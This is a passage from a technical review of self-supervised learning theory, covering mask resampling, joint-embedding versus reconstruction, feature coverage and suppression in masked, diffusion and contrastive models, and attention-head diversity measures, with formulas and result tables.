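The last two rows of the table differ only in whether the mask changes. With a fixed mask, each image gives the network the same prediction problem on every pass, so the network can fit the particular values that are hidden. In the linear model, more masks per example raised the training error but lowered the error on new data.

Medina Moreira and colleagues measure the benefit by giving each example a fixed set of $K$ masks. $K = 1$ is static masking, and a very large $K$ approaches dynamic masking, where every pass has a new mask. For a weak pattern, the number of examples per input value at which the network begins to recover it is approximately

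$$\alpha_K \approx \alpha_\infty\Big(1 + \frac{b}{K}\Big), \qquad b = \frac{1}{2\rho(1-\rho)} - 1, \qquad \alpha_\infty = \frac{\kappa_2}{\beta^2},$$

where $\alpha_\infty$ is the threshold for dynamic masking and $\kappa_2$ the average of the squared noise variances. The formula comes from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is often accurate but doesn't amount to a proof. The bracket shows how many times more examples are necessary than with dynamic masking:

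| Masking ratio | 1 mask per example | 10 masks per example |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.92 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.1 |
| 75% | 2.67 | 1.17 |

Reusing masks does the least harm when half the values are hidden. The harm grows towards either extreme, where each mask leaves few values to predict or few to predict from. Using ten masks removes nine tenths of this harm at any masking ratio.

When the pattern is stronger, dynamic masking can also favour the cleaner inputs as soon as recovery begins, while static masking responds to all inputs alike. In one set of calculations with 95% of the values hidden, static masking needed 2.28 examples per input value for each of three noise distributions with the same mean and the same $\kappa_2$. Dynamic masking needed between 0.44 and 0.55, with the lowest figure for a distribution in which a few inputs were very noisy and the rest were fairly clean.

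Experiments with deep networks support the general trend, though they don't test the formula. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder's features generally improved as $K$ rose from 1 to 32. For ViT-B, random cropping and flipping closed much of the gap between static and dynamic masking, mainly by improving the static version, probably because a fixed mask covers different content each time the crop changes. The standard MAE recipe uses both cropping and new masks, which makes it hard to see how much the masks contribute. With longer training and a longer probe, dynamic masking alone reached 61.5% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-100, about the same as a published MAE result of 61.2%.

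For text, Medina Moreira and colleagues trained BERT-Medium, a version with 8 layers and about 51 million parameters. Every sequence appeared 109 times with 15% of its tokens hidden, and only the number of different masks varied. After fine-tuning, the scores were:

| Masks per sequence | MNLI | Average of eight GLUE tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.9 | 62.7 |
| 10 | 76.3 | 65.8 |
| New each time | 76.8 | 66.4 |

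Using ten masks per sequence produced most of the gain. An earlier comparison for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, had found only a modest benefit from dynamic masking, but its static version already used ten masks per sequence. Each average comes from three pre-training runs, and the ranking was the same on every task but one of the eight, RTE, a small dataset on which all the models did poorly.

Resampling masks can help only when a model trains on the same text more than once. If each text is used only once, static and dynamic masking are equivalent. Resampling should matter most where data are scarce and training makes many passes over them.

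### When joint-embedding methods have the advantage

Joint-embedding methods discard irrelevant variation by changing it between two views of an image. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods with reconstruction in a linear model. In the paper's data, some directions hold important features and the others hold irrelevant variation. The augmentation, a random change to each input, partly imitates the irrelevant variation. Let $c$ be the strength of this imitation, with $c = 1$ when the augmentation adds as much irrelevant variation as the data already contain.

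A supervised network can learn to ignore the irrelevant directions with any augmentation if it has enough examples, because it sees the same label with many different values of the noise. Both self-supervised methods need $c$ to exceed some threshold, even with unlimited data. The thresholds differ because the methods rank directions differently. For a direction with variance $\lambda$ to which the augmentation adds variance $\nu$, the ranking depends on

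$$\text{reconstruction: } \frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda+\nu} \qquad\qquad \text{joint embedding: } \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\nu}.$$

Reconstruction prioritizes features by how much variance the network can restore, as in the denoising model above. Joint embedding instead prioritizes them by the fraction of their variance that survives the augmentation, so a nuisance feature gains no advantage from having a large variance.

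For instance, let every important feature have variance 1, and let the augmentation also add variance 0.5 to each of them. An important feature then scores 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67 under both rules. An irrelevant direction with variance $\lambda$ receives added variance $c^2\lambda$, so it scores $\lambda/(1+c^2)$ under reconstruction and $1/(1+c^2)$ under joint embedding. To push it below 0.67, the imitation must be at least this strong:

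| Irrelevant variance | Reconstruction | Joint embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 2.24 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 5.39 | 0.71 |

When the irrelevant variation is weak, reconstruction works without tailored augmentation, while joint embedding needs some. When the variation is strong, reconstruction needs an augmentation that exaggerates it several times over, while joint embedding needs no more than before. Van Assel and colleagues found this in linear models trained on handwritten digits with artificial noise, pictures of clothing, and measurements of gene activity.

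They then tested deep networks on ImageNet-100 with three kinds of image corruption. BYOL is a self-distillation method similar to DINO. The table gives the relative loss in linear-probe accuracy between the mildest and the most severe level of each corruption:

| Method | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 27.9% | 27.3% | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| BYOL | 12.0% | 16.1% | 9.0% | 12.4% |
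| DINO | 12.4% | 12.7% | 6.5% | 10.5% |

On average, MAE lost at least twice as much as either joint-embedding method, and it had started a few points behind them. The direction agrees with the theory but supports it only weakly. Pixelation and blur mostly remove detail from an image, whereas the theory is about irrelevant variation added to it. DINO and BYOL also normally train on blurred views, which could account for some of their resistance to blur. The theory describes a reconstruction loss over the whole input, while MAE's loss covers only hidden patches and so doesn't reward the network for encoding independent noise, however strong.

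The choice between the two families is also less strict than the theory suggests. A method can replace the pixels with learned targets, which need not contain the nuisance, or keep the pixels and borrow the other family's augmentations. *Masked Swingers* (Fuller, Lowe and colleagues, 2026) does the latter. It alters and masks each image in two different ways, encodes both versions and swaps their class tokens before decoding. The decoder then has to restore each version with the help of the other's class token, so that token is most useful when it leaves out details specific to one view.

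With equal pre-training compute, the full version of this method recognised handwritten characters from a single example with 83% accuracy, compared with 48% for MAE. A milder version, which swaps the tokens for only half the images, scored 77%. It also did better than MAE at finding similar images, but slightly worse on the ImageNet linear probe (63.9% against 65.0%). Fuller and colleagues found that the best share of swapped images rose with the strength of the augmentation, from a quarter for weak augmentation to three quarters for strong augmentation on most tasks.

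## Feature diversity as coverage of everything that marks a class

"Feature diversity" has at least four meanings in research on these objectives:

- coverage, the share of the features marking a class that a network has learned;
- balance, or how evenly a network represents strong and weak patterns;
- difference among attention heads and among tokens;
- effective dimension, the number of independent directions that a set of representations occupies to a meaningful degree.

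An encoder can have full coverage of a class's features but poor balance and a low effective dimension. Suppose it detects a car's wheels, windows and headlights but responds to wheels a hundred times as strongly as to the rest. Its effective dimension is close to one, because its representations vary almost entirely along the wheel direction. The theoretical work on masking and denoising mostly concerns coverage and balance.

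### Why a classifier can stop at one feature

The theory of coverage began with a puzzle about ensembles. Training ten copies of a network that differ only in their random starting weights and averaging their outputs improves accuracy on new images, even though each copy already classifies every training image correctly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, explain this by supposing that the copies have learned different features.

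A car is recognisable by its wheels, windows or headlights. Most photographs show all of these and are called "multi-view" images. In a "single-view" image some are missing, as when a car faces the camera and its wheels are out of sight. The simplest version of the theory has two classes with two features each. In each class, 80% of images show both features, 10% show only the first and 10% show only the second.

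Suppose the network learns to detect wheels before windows. It then classifies all the multi-view images and half of the single-view ones correctly, which is 90% of the total. Once it is confident about these images, they barely change the weights. The network could learn about windows from the remaining 10%, but there are too few of them, so it memorises them by their random noise instead. It ends up with 100% accuracy on the training images and 90% on new ones.

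Hong and colleagues adapted this model to study fine labels, where the network fails to learn a feature because it is rare. Here the two features are equally common, and the random starting weights determine which one the network learns. The theory uses an activation function that raises small responses to a power $q$. With $q = 3$, a detector's response grows at a rate proportional to its square, so a small lead widens quickly. If the responses to wheels and windows start at 0.012 and 0.010, the window response is only 0.057 when the wheel response reaches 1.

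Allen-Zhu and Li prove that when there are many classes and a share $\mu$ of the images are single-view, a single network's error lies between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$. Averaging the outputs of enough networks reduces the error to at most $0.01\mu$. A single new network of the same size can match that if it trains on the averaged outputs instead of the labels, because those outputs are higher when both features are present. The original network was therefore large enough to learn both features, but training on the labels did not lead it to learn the second.

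Real networks behave similarly. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-34 (a 34-layer convolutional network) scored 71.7% on average, and ten of them together scored 76.9%. A single network trained on their averaged outputs scored 73.7%. Training the ten as one large network gave only 68.9%, so the gain doesn't come from size. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) treats the multi-view idea as one possible explanation of such gains.

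In a more direct test, Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks on the output of an intermediate layer and deleted seven eighths of its channels. Single networks' accuracy fell from 76.1% to 70.8%, but an ensemble's fell only from 80.3% to 78.8%. This shows that there are many ways to recognise the same image, but not that a classifier learns only one of them. There is some evidence that it learns more. Chen, Luo and Li (2020) clustered the local features of a supervised ImageNet network in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, and image regions tended to group by object part, such as the parts of a dog's face. A classifier may well represent several parts but rely on few of them for its answer.

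### A proof that masked pre-training finds every feature

Pan, Zhou and Yan (2022), in *Towards Understanding Why Mask Reconstruction Pretraining Helps in Downstream Tasks*, use the same data model to ask what changes if the network trains on masked images before it sees any labels. There are $k$ classes, and class $i$ has two features, $\mathbf{v}_{i,1}$ and $\mathbf{v}_{i,2}$. As in the version of Hong and colleagues, all the feature vectors are perpendicular and equally long (here, of length 1). Each feature in an image occupies $C_p$ patches. A patch with feature $\mathbf{v}$ is

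$$\mathbf{x}_p = z_p\,\mathbf{v} + \text{traces of other features} + \text{Gaussian noise},$$

where $z_p$ is the feature's strength in that patch. In a single-view image, one of the two class features is strong and the other faint. Images also contain some weaker features of other classes, like a headlight that resembles a cat's eye.

The encoder is a convolutional network with two layers. It has $km$ kernels, which are pattern detectors that the network applies to every patch. Kernel $r$ has weights $\mathbf{w}_r$ and adds up its responses over the image:

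$$h_r(X) = \sum_p \overline{\mathrm{ReLU}}(\langle \mathbf{w}_r, \mathbf{x}_p \rangle).$$

The bar marks the activation function described above, which suppresses small responses and is linear for large ones.

Pan and colleagues concentrate on methods with learned targets, such as data2vec, in which a student network sees a masked image and predicts a teacher network's output for the full one. If each patch stays visible with probability $\theta$, the loss for one image is

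$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_r \Big(\hat{h}_r(X) - \frac{1}{\theta}\,h_r(\epsilon X)\Big)^2,$$

where $\hat{h}_r$ is the teacher's response, $\epsilon X$ is the masked image and the factor $1/\theta$ makes up for the missing patches.

This loss has a separate term for each kernel, which is the main difference from classification. In a classifier, the wheel kernel and the window kernel both feed the output for "car", so once the wheel kernel has made that output high enough, the window kernel stops learning. With this loss, the window kernel has its own error, which the wheel kernel can't reduce.

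The first theorem describes the encoder after pre-training, for a sufficiently large number of classes and with high probability. Leaving out logarithmic factors:

- For each of the $2k$ features, at least one kernel's alignment with it grows from at most about $1/\sqrt{k}$ to a roughly constant size.
- A kernel that has captured one feature keeps an alignment of at most about $1/\sqrt{k}$ with every other.

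The network therefore learns every feature, and each kernel learns at most one. By a second theorem, after fine-tuning on labelled images from the same distribution, the network classifies a new image correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as $k$ grows, whether the image is single-view or multi-view. With supervised training alone, the network classifies about half of the single-view images correctly. If 20% of images are single-view, accuracy is about 90% without pre-training and almost 100% with it.

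Both theorems also hold for a version that reconstructs patches as MAE does, provided that the activation function suppresses small responses more strongly than in the teacher-student version, where the teacher already filters out some of the faint traces.

### What the pictures and transfer scores add

To test the theory, Pan and colleagues pre-trained a ResNet-50 with SimMIM for 300 passes through ImageNet and fine-tuned it for 100. They then made heat maps with Eigen-CAM, a method that uses principal components of a network's activations to mark the regions behind its prediction. On one car, the map for a supervised network covered the front window, and the map for the pre-trained network also covered the door handle. On an aeroplane, the supervised network's map covered the tail, and the pre-trained network's map covered the nose as well. Maps for ViT-B networks trained with MAE or data2vec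 also covered more of the object than maps for supervised networks.

These pictures are weak evidence because there are only a handful of them, with no count of how often the pattern holds. They also show networks after fine-tuning with labels, since Eigen-CAM needs a trained classifier. A larger highlighted area may not mean more features, either. In one example, the map for the supervised network highlighted one side of a car's tail and the map for MAE highlighted both sides, which could be the same feature twice. A better test would cover one part of the object at a time and measure how many different parts a network can recognise it from.

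Masked pre-training gives better scores on all the later tasks. Pascal VOC is a smaller collection of photographs, and AP75 is a detection score that counts a box only if it fits the object closely.

| Task | Supervised ResNet-50 | Masked pre-training, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 76.2% | 78.0% |
| Pascal VOC classification | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Pascal VOC detection (AP75) | 58.8 | 63.2 |

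The theory predicts gains like these, but they could have other causes. The pre-trained network had 300 extra passes through the images, and its pre-training objective may have produced better features without producing more of them.

### How far the assumptions hold

The teacher in the main version of the proof is an unusual one. In data2vec, as in DINO, it is a running average of earlier students, but in the proof it is the current student with all its weights multiplied by

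$$\tau = 1 + \frac{1-\theta}{C_p\,\theta} + (\text{a term that shrinks during training}).$$

Averaged over all masks, the loss contains a penalty on large responses, which alone would weaken the kernels. For a large response spread evenly over $C_p$ patches, the fraction in $\tau$ exactly offsets this penalty. With 75% of the patches hidden and ten patches per feature, this fraction is 0.3. The shrinking term leaves a small upward push, so each kernel learns to respond more strongly to whatever it already detects. The same calculation works for a feature that occupies a single patch, even though no visible patch would reveal that feature when its patch is hidden. This part of the result therefore seems to depend more on the choice of teacher than on predicting hidden parts from visible ones. The MAE version has no such teacher, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

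The features in the model are also unusually easy to separate. Real features overlap, since wheels and headlights are both round and have similar edges. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that nearly perpendicular features would also work, but strongly overlapping ones might not, because one kernel could respond to several of them. The network also has enough room for every feature, and the data has none of the large irrelevant variation, such as bright skies, that Balestriero and LeCun see as the main problem with reconstruction. Within a class, the features are equally common and equally strong on average, so the theorem doesn't explain how masked prediction could teach rare ones.

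"Sufficiently large" can mean very large here. In Pan and colleagues' example setting, the faint feature of a single-view image has strength $k^{-0.01}$, where $k$ is the number of classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes this is 0.93, which is not faint, and it falls to 0.1 only at $10^{100}$ classes. Other settings are possible, but the theorem's numbers clearly aren't predictions for real datasets.

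Pan and colleagues analyse a shallow convolutional network, which makes the comparison with Allen-Zhu and Li's result direct, and they say that transformers are much harder to analyse. One consequence of the theorem can still be checked on real transformers. If each kernel held one class feature and little else, a linear classifier on the frozen encoder should work almost as well as fine-tuning. But MAE's linear score is far below its fine-tuned score, and the attentive probe closes only about half of the gap. The real encoder may contain every feature, but it apparently doesn't have a separate, clean detector for each one.

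Finally, the second theorem assumes that the pre-training and downstream images come from the same distribution, which fits the common practice of pre-training and fine-tuning on ImageNet. For tasks that share only some features with the pre-training data, Pan and colleagues argue informally that spare kernels can learn the new features during fine-tuning. But those kernels would learn from labels, and according to the theory, a network trained on labels stops learning new features early.

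### Balance in diffusion models

A network can detect every feature and still represent some too faintly to matter much. *On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies the balance between features in a model with only two patches per image. One patch contains the signal, a fixed vector $\boldsymbol{\mu}_1$ or $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{-1}$ depending on the class. The other contains noise, random values $\boldsymbol{\xi}_i$ that differ for every image $i$ and are unrelated to the class. This noise is part of the image and is separate from the noise that a diffusion model adds.

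With $d$ values per patch, $n$ training images and noise of standard deviation $\sigma_\xi$, the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert}{\sigma_\xi\sqrt{d}}.$$

The paper compares two small networks of similar design, one that predicts the diffusion noise and one that classifies. It measures how strongly each network's weights $\mathbf{w}$ align with the signal and with the noise of the training images.

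Early in training, each step of denoising adds a nearly constant amount to both alignments. The signal gains in proportion to $\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert^2$, because it recurs across images. The noise of any one image has a squared length of about $\sigma_\xi^2 d$, but it appears in only one of $n$ images, so its gain is proportional to $\sigma_\xi^2 d/n$. The ratio of the two is

$$\frac{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert^2}{\sigma_\xi^2\,d/n} = n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2.$$

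Han and colleagues prove that training can settle at a point where the alignments still have this ratio, up to a constant factor.

In the classifier, each step multiplies the alignments instead. Suppose the signal grows by 2% per step and the noise by 1%. With additive growth the signal would stay about twice as strong as the noise, but with multiplication it is 138 times as strong after 500 steps. The classifier therefore switches sharply from learning almost only the noise when $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is below some constant to learning almost only the signal when it is above a larger constant.

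In the experiments, with 30 artificial images of 1,000 values per patch and $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2 = 0.75$, the classifier learned mainly noise. It got every training image right but only about 50% of new ones, no better than guessing. At 6.75 it learned the signal and classified everything correctly. Han and colleagues tried five values, and the classifier learned signal and noise to about the same degree at only one of them, $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2 = 3$. The diffusion model learned both at every value, in proportions that changed gradually.

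They also placed handwritten zeros and ones next to patches of pure noise, with 50 training images of each digit. When they dimmed the digits to a tenth of their brightness, the classifier again learned mostly noise and scored about 50% on new images. At half brightness, it scored nearly 100%. The diffusion model restored both the digit and the noise at both brightness levels. The pattern was the same with all ten digits.

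The word "balanced" makes this result sound better than it is. The noise in a training image never recurs, so learning it amounts to memorising that image. At $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2 = 0.75$ the diffusion model even learns more noise than signal. It keeps some of the signal where the classifier loses it, which could be useful if a later classifier can pick it out. But it also keeps noise where the classifier has learned to ignore it.

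The balance also depends on the amount of data. With the signal of the weaker artificial example, 3,000 images instead of 30 would raise the ratio from 0.75 to 75, and the diffusion model, too, would learn mainly signal. The proof needs far more dimensions than the experiments had. The required $d$ grows like $n^7m^5$, where $n$ is the number of images and $m$ is the number of neurons. For 30 images and 20 neurons, this is about $7 \times 10^{16}$, ignoring constant factors.

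Han and colleagues hypothesize that diffusion models may also learn rare or weak features well, and the early growth rates make this plausible. A feature found in 1% of images would gain about a hundredth as much per step as an equally strong feature found in all of them, so it would be faint but still present. In a classifier with multiplicative growth, the rare feature could fall behind by a much larger factor.

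### What contrastive learning leaves out

Contrastive learning has no labels that could let it stop early, but it can stop early all the same. Chen, Luo and Li call this feature suppression: when two views of an image share several features, an easy one can prevent the network from learning the others. They tested SimCLR, the method of Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, on pictures with two handwritten digits. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. A linear probe then had to recognise digits of the smaller size:

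| Pre-training | Other digit 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 60 pixels | 80 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, $\tau = 0.05$ | 97.8% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
| SimCLR, $\tau = 0.2$ | 98.7% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| Supervised | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| None (random weights) | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

Accuracy on the larger digit stayed above 97% with SimCLR, so the network had learned to match views by that digit alone. Competition between unequal features seems to be the cause, because SimCLR worked well with eight digits of equal size. SimCLR's local features on ImageNet also grouped by object part, as the supervised network's did.

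In another test, they gave each image extra channels containing a random number, the same in both views. Fewer than 15 bits were enough to make SimCLR ignore the colour channels of CIFAR-10 entirely, because picking out the matching view in a batch of 1,024 images takes only 11 bits. Once the random number supplies those bits, the loss can hardly fall further. A larger batch helps little, since each additional bit requires doubling the batch size. BYOL had the same problem in a preliminary test.

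The contrastive loss doesn't force a network to suppress any particular feature. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proves that for any one feature, some encoder that ignores it and some encoder that distinguishes its values both reach the lowest possible loss, so something other than the minimum loss must determine which one training finds.

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, point to gradient descent's bias toward simple solutions. In their linear model, when the representation has too few dimensions for all the features, the solution with the smallest weights keeps only those that vary most. If the feature that marks the class isn't among them, it is lost completely. More dimensions should help, and on CIFAR-100 with one random bit added, widening the network from 4 to 128 raised accuracy on the fine classes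 from 11.7% to 38.5%. This is only partial support, since wider networks usually do better anyway. But if the augmentations disturb the class feature and leave the irrelevant ones intact, the theory predicts that the class feature will be suppressed at any width.

Labels don't necessarily solve the problem. Xue and colleagues also trained a contrastive network to treat all images with the same label as matching, using the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100. Its accuracy on the 100 fine classes rose for about 200 passes through the data, then fell to 26.1% as the network lost the finer features it had learned. Adding the ordinary contrastive loss raised the final accuracy to 41.4%.

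### Whether reconstruction escapes suppression

The random numbers that disabled SimCLR had little effect on a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses its input and reconstructs it. In *Zero-Flow Encoders*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with MAE on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They put a different random watermark in the top left corner of each image, covering a ninth of the image, and trained linear probes on the resulting features.

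| Dataset | Method | Clean images | With watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | SimCLR | 70.2% | 10.0% |
| STL-10 | MAE | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| ImageNet | SimCLR | 15.3% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | MAE | 8.3% | 8.1% |

SimCLR fell to chance on both datasets, while MAE's accuracy hardly changed. SimCLR can match two views using the watermark alone, but the watermark doesn't help MAE reconstruct the other eight ninths of the picture, where every hidden patch adds its own error. The comparison is limited because SimCLR used a small convolutional network and MAE a transformer, and all the ImageNet scores are very low. Avoiding suppression this way also has a drawback, since MAE scored almost 15 points lower than SimCLR on clean STL-10 images.

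Reconstruction can still neglect features for reasons specific to the method. Plain linear reconstruction keeps whatever varies most, the same rule that Xue and colleagues give for a representation that is too small. MAE may resist a watermark in one corner but still perform worse when irrelevant variation covers the whole image. In tests by Van Assel and colleagues, noise and blur over the whole image hurt MAE more than they hurt DINO or BYOL.

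Features with wide coverage can also include information that no classifier needs. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* finds that representations from the masked image methods it examines contain a consistent amount of variation unrelated to meaning, which is absent from purely contrastive representations. One known kind is information about a patch's position in the image.

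Some researchers have added a reconstruction loss to contrastive training. According to *Learning the Unlearned* (2024), this reduces suppression but takes too much computation for training on the scale of CLIP, a contrastive model that matches images with text.

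## Feature diversity across attention heads, tokens and dimensions

The twelve heads in a transformer layer do little more than a single head could if they all average over the same patches. If all 196 patches of a picture end up with nearly the same vector, a classifier can't use those vectors to tell a bird from the sky behind it. Researchers also measure diversity in the attention weights and in the representations, because counting the features a network has learned doesn't reveal either problem.

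### Three measurements

Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much a token's attention depends on the token's own position. Pick one of the $N$ tokens at random as the query $q$, then pick a token $k$ with probability equal to the attention weight from $q$ to $k$. Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, compute

$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}$$

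where $H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of each pick on its own, and the mutual information $I(q,k)$ is the amount by which knowing $q$ reduces the uncertainty about $k$. NMI is 0 if every token has the same attention map and 1 if each token attends to a single token that no other token attends to.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, such as the outputs of two heads or the representations of two tokens in an image. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

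The singular value spectrum describes a whole set of vectors. Stacked as the rows of a matrix, the vectors have singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how far the set extends along each of its independent directions. The effective rank turns the spectrum into one number:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The effective rank is $d$ for a set with $d$ equal singular values and 1 for a set that lies along one line.

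In a simple example, an image has two tokens, whose value vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). In one head, both tokens give the first token a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1. In another, each token gives itself a weight of 0.9 and the other token 0.1.

| | Identical attention | Different attention |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) |
| NMI | 0 | 0.53 |
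| Cosine similarity of the outputs | 1 | 0.22 |
| Singular values | 1.28 and 0 | 1 and 0.8 |
| Effective rank | 1 | 1.99 |

A transformer layer adds an attention head's output to each token's existing vector. If the head attends identically for two tokens, it shifts both by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change.

A high NMI isn't good in itself. If every token attended only to itself, the NMI would be 1, but the tokens would exchange no information. All twelve heads could also share this pattern, so a high NMI doesn't mean that the heads differ.

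### Contrastive and masked transformers compared

Park and colleagues applied these measurements to two ViT-B encoders pre-trained on ImageNet, one with MoCo v3 and one with SimMIM. MoCo v3's later layers attend across the whole image and have a much lower NMI than SimMIM's. Their attention maps show almost the same object outline even for two distant patches. SimMIM's attention goes mostly to nearby and similar patches, so it differs from patch to patch.

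The cosine similarities between heads and between tokens are also higher in MoCo v3's later layers. Moving from ViT-S to ViT-B, which adds heads, made SimMIM's heads more varied but hardly changed MoCo v3's. In further checks of attention range and NMI, DINO resembled MoCo v3, while MAE and BEiT resembled SimMIM. A few heads in MoCo v3's third layer are exceptions, with an NMI close to 1.

MoCo v3's uniform attention adds nearly the same vector to every token in an image, so its layers hardly change the spread of tokens within the image and sometimes reduce it. But the layers move different images in different directions, so the images' average tokens spread out. SimMIM's layers spread out the tokens within each image but hardly separate the images. Its last few layers reduce the spread of tokens again. Park and colleagues think these layers act as a decoder, which fits SimMIM's lack of a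 separate one.

SimMIM and MoCo v3 also respond to different kinds of detail. A Fourier analysis, which separates gradual changes across the image from rapid ones, found more rapid variation in SimMIM's representations than in MoCo v3's. Stylized ImageNet contains photographs repainted with the textures of other pictures, so shape and texture indicate different labels. On these images, a linear probe on MoCo v3 relied more on shape than a supervised network did, and a probe on SimMIM relied more on texture. Fine-grained noise also lowered SimMIM's accuracy more than MoCo v3's.

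Park and colleagues use these differences to explain the methods' scores. MoCo v3 does better on the linear probe because it separates whole images, and shape is a good guide to what an object is. After fine-tuning, SimMIM does better in larger networks such as ViT-L and ViT-H, but MoCo v3 is still ahead in the two smallest, ViT-Ti and ViT-S. They argue that uniform attention wastes the additional heads and layers of a large network.

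Most of this evidence is correlational, but one experiment changed the attention directly. Park and colleagues trained MoCo v3 with masks that limited each patch's attention to its surroundings. As the permitted area shrank, linear-probe accuracy fell and fine-tuned accuracy rose, so local attention seems to contribute to SimMIM's pattern of scores. Fine-tuning reduces this diversity, though. It considerably lowers the NMI of SimMIM's later layers and also narrows the difference in texture bias between the two methods.

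If SimMIM and MoCo v3 learn different things, combining them should help. Park and colleagues trained a network on the weighted sum $(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimMIM}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MoCo}}$. On ImageNet, some weightings beat both methods on the linear probe and after fine-tuning. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the early layers had varied attention like SimMIM's and the late layers had uniform attention like MoCo v3's. The table gives accuracy on iNaturalist 2018 and mIoU on ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with a label for every pixel.

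| Training | iNaturalist 2018 | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| SimMIM alone | 62.1% | 35.4 |
| Combined, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 68.8% | 42.2 |
| MoCo v3 alone | 66.2% | 39.7 |

The ADE20K column fits poorly with Park and colleagues' argument that uniform tokens make contrastive networks unsuitable for dense prediction, since MoCo v3 beats SimMIM there by more than four points. The test set-up may be partly responsible, because SimMIM's ViT-B scores 47.6 on the same dataset in *Contrastive Learning Rivals Masked Image Modeling in Fine-tuning via Feature Distillation* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2022). DINO scores 46.2 in that paper, so the advantage of varied tokens is small even in that comparison.

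### The case that masked features occupy few dimensions

In *How Mask Matters*, Zhang, Wang and Wang (2022) reach a less favourable conclusion about diversity in masked networks. They argue that masked reconstruction is an implicit form of contrastive learning, without the part that pushes the representations of different images apart.

Let $x_1$ be the visible part of an image, $x_2$ its hidden part and $h(x_1)$ the network's prediction of $x_2$, with predictions and targets scaled to length 1. The argument goes as follows:

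1. Suppose two different visible parts, $x_1$ and $x_1^+$, have the same hidden part $x_2$. This might be two cars with different bodies and the same wheels.
2. Training pulls both $h(x_1)$ and $h(x_1^+)$ towards $x_2$.
3. The two predictions must therefore be close to each other. If the average squared error is $L$, their average squared distance is at most $4L$, which means that their average cosine similarity is at least $1 - 2L$.
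4. If the decoder roughly preserves distances, the encoder's representations of $x_1$ and $x_1^+$ must be close as well.

The visible parts thus act like the two matching views in contrastive learning, without anyone having to pair them. The published proof compares the network with an ordinary autoencoder that has error $\varepsilon$, and shows that the average similarity between predictions is at least $1 - 2(L+\varepsilon)$. If $L + \varepsilon = 0.1$, the average similarity is at least 0.8. If $L + \varepsilon = 0.5$, the bound is zero and guarantees only that the average similarity is not negative.

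The first step is the weak one for photographs, because two photographs almost never have hidden parts with identical pixels. Words repeat exactly, so the argument fits text better. *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends it to BERT, whose loss pulls the representation of a context towards the vector of the missing word. If "hairy" is missing from a sentence about a dog and from one about a coconut, the loss pulls the representations of both contexts towards the same vector.

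MAE has no loss term that pushes the representations of different images apart. Its fixed targets keep it from collapsing to a constant, but its representations can still collapse onto a few directions. The 2026 paper proves this with a dataset in which every image consists of one patch repeated $K$ times and no two images have the same patch. Any visible patch then identifies the image, so the encoder can represent image $i$ as $Q_i\mathbf{v}$, where $Q_i$ is a number unique to that image and $\mathbf{v}$ is a fixed vector. These representations all lie on one line, yet a flexible enough decoder can restore every image perfectly from them.

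This proves only that a low loss permits such a collapse. Whether training leads to it is an empirical question, and on ImageNet-100 Zhang and colleagues found that the effective rank of MAE's features fell steadily during training. To counter this they add a uniformity term, which penalises similarity between the representations of unrelated views $x_1$ and $x_1^-$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x_1)^\top f(x_1^-))^2\big]$$

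Here $f$ is the encoder. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the effective rank became much higher. The table combines results from both papers. ImageNet-C contains corrupted ImageNet images, and its row gives the average over 15 kinds of corruption.

| Test | MAE | With uniformity term |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, CIFAR-10 (ViT-B) | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Linear probe, ImageNet-100 (ViT-B) | 61.2% | 67.5% |
| Linear probe, ImageNet (ViT-B) | 55.4% | 58.5% |
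| Linear probe, ImageNet-C | 15.0% | 30.9% |
| Fine-tuning, ImageNet (ViT-B) | 82.9% | 83.0% |
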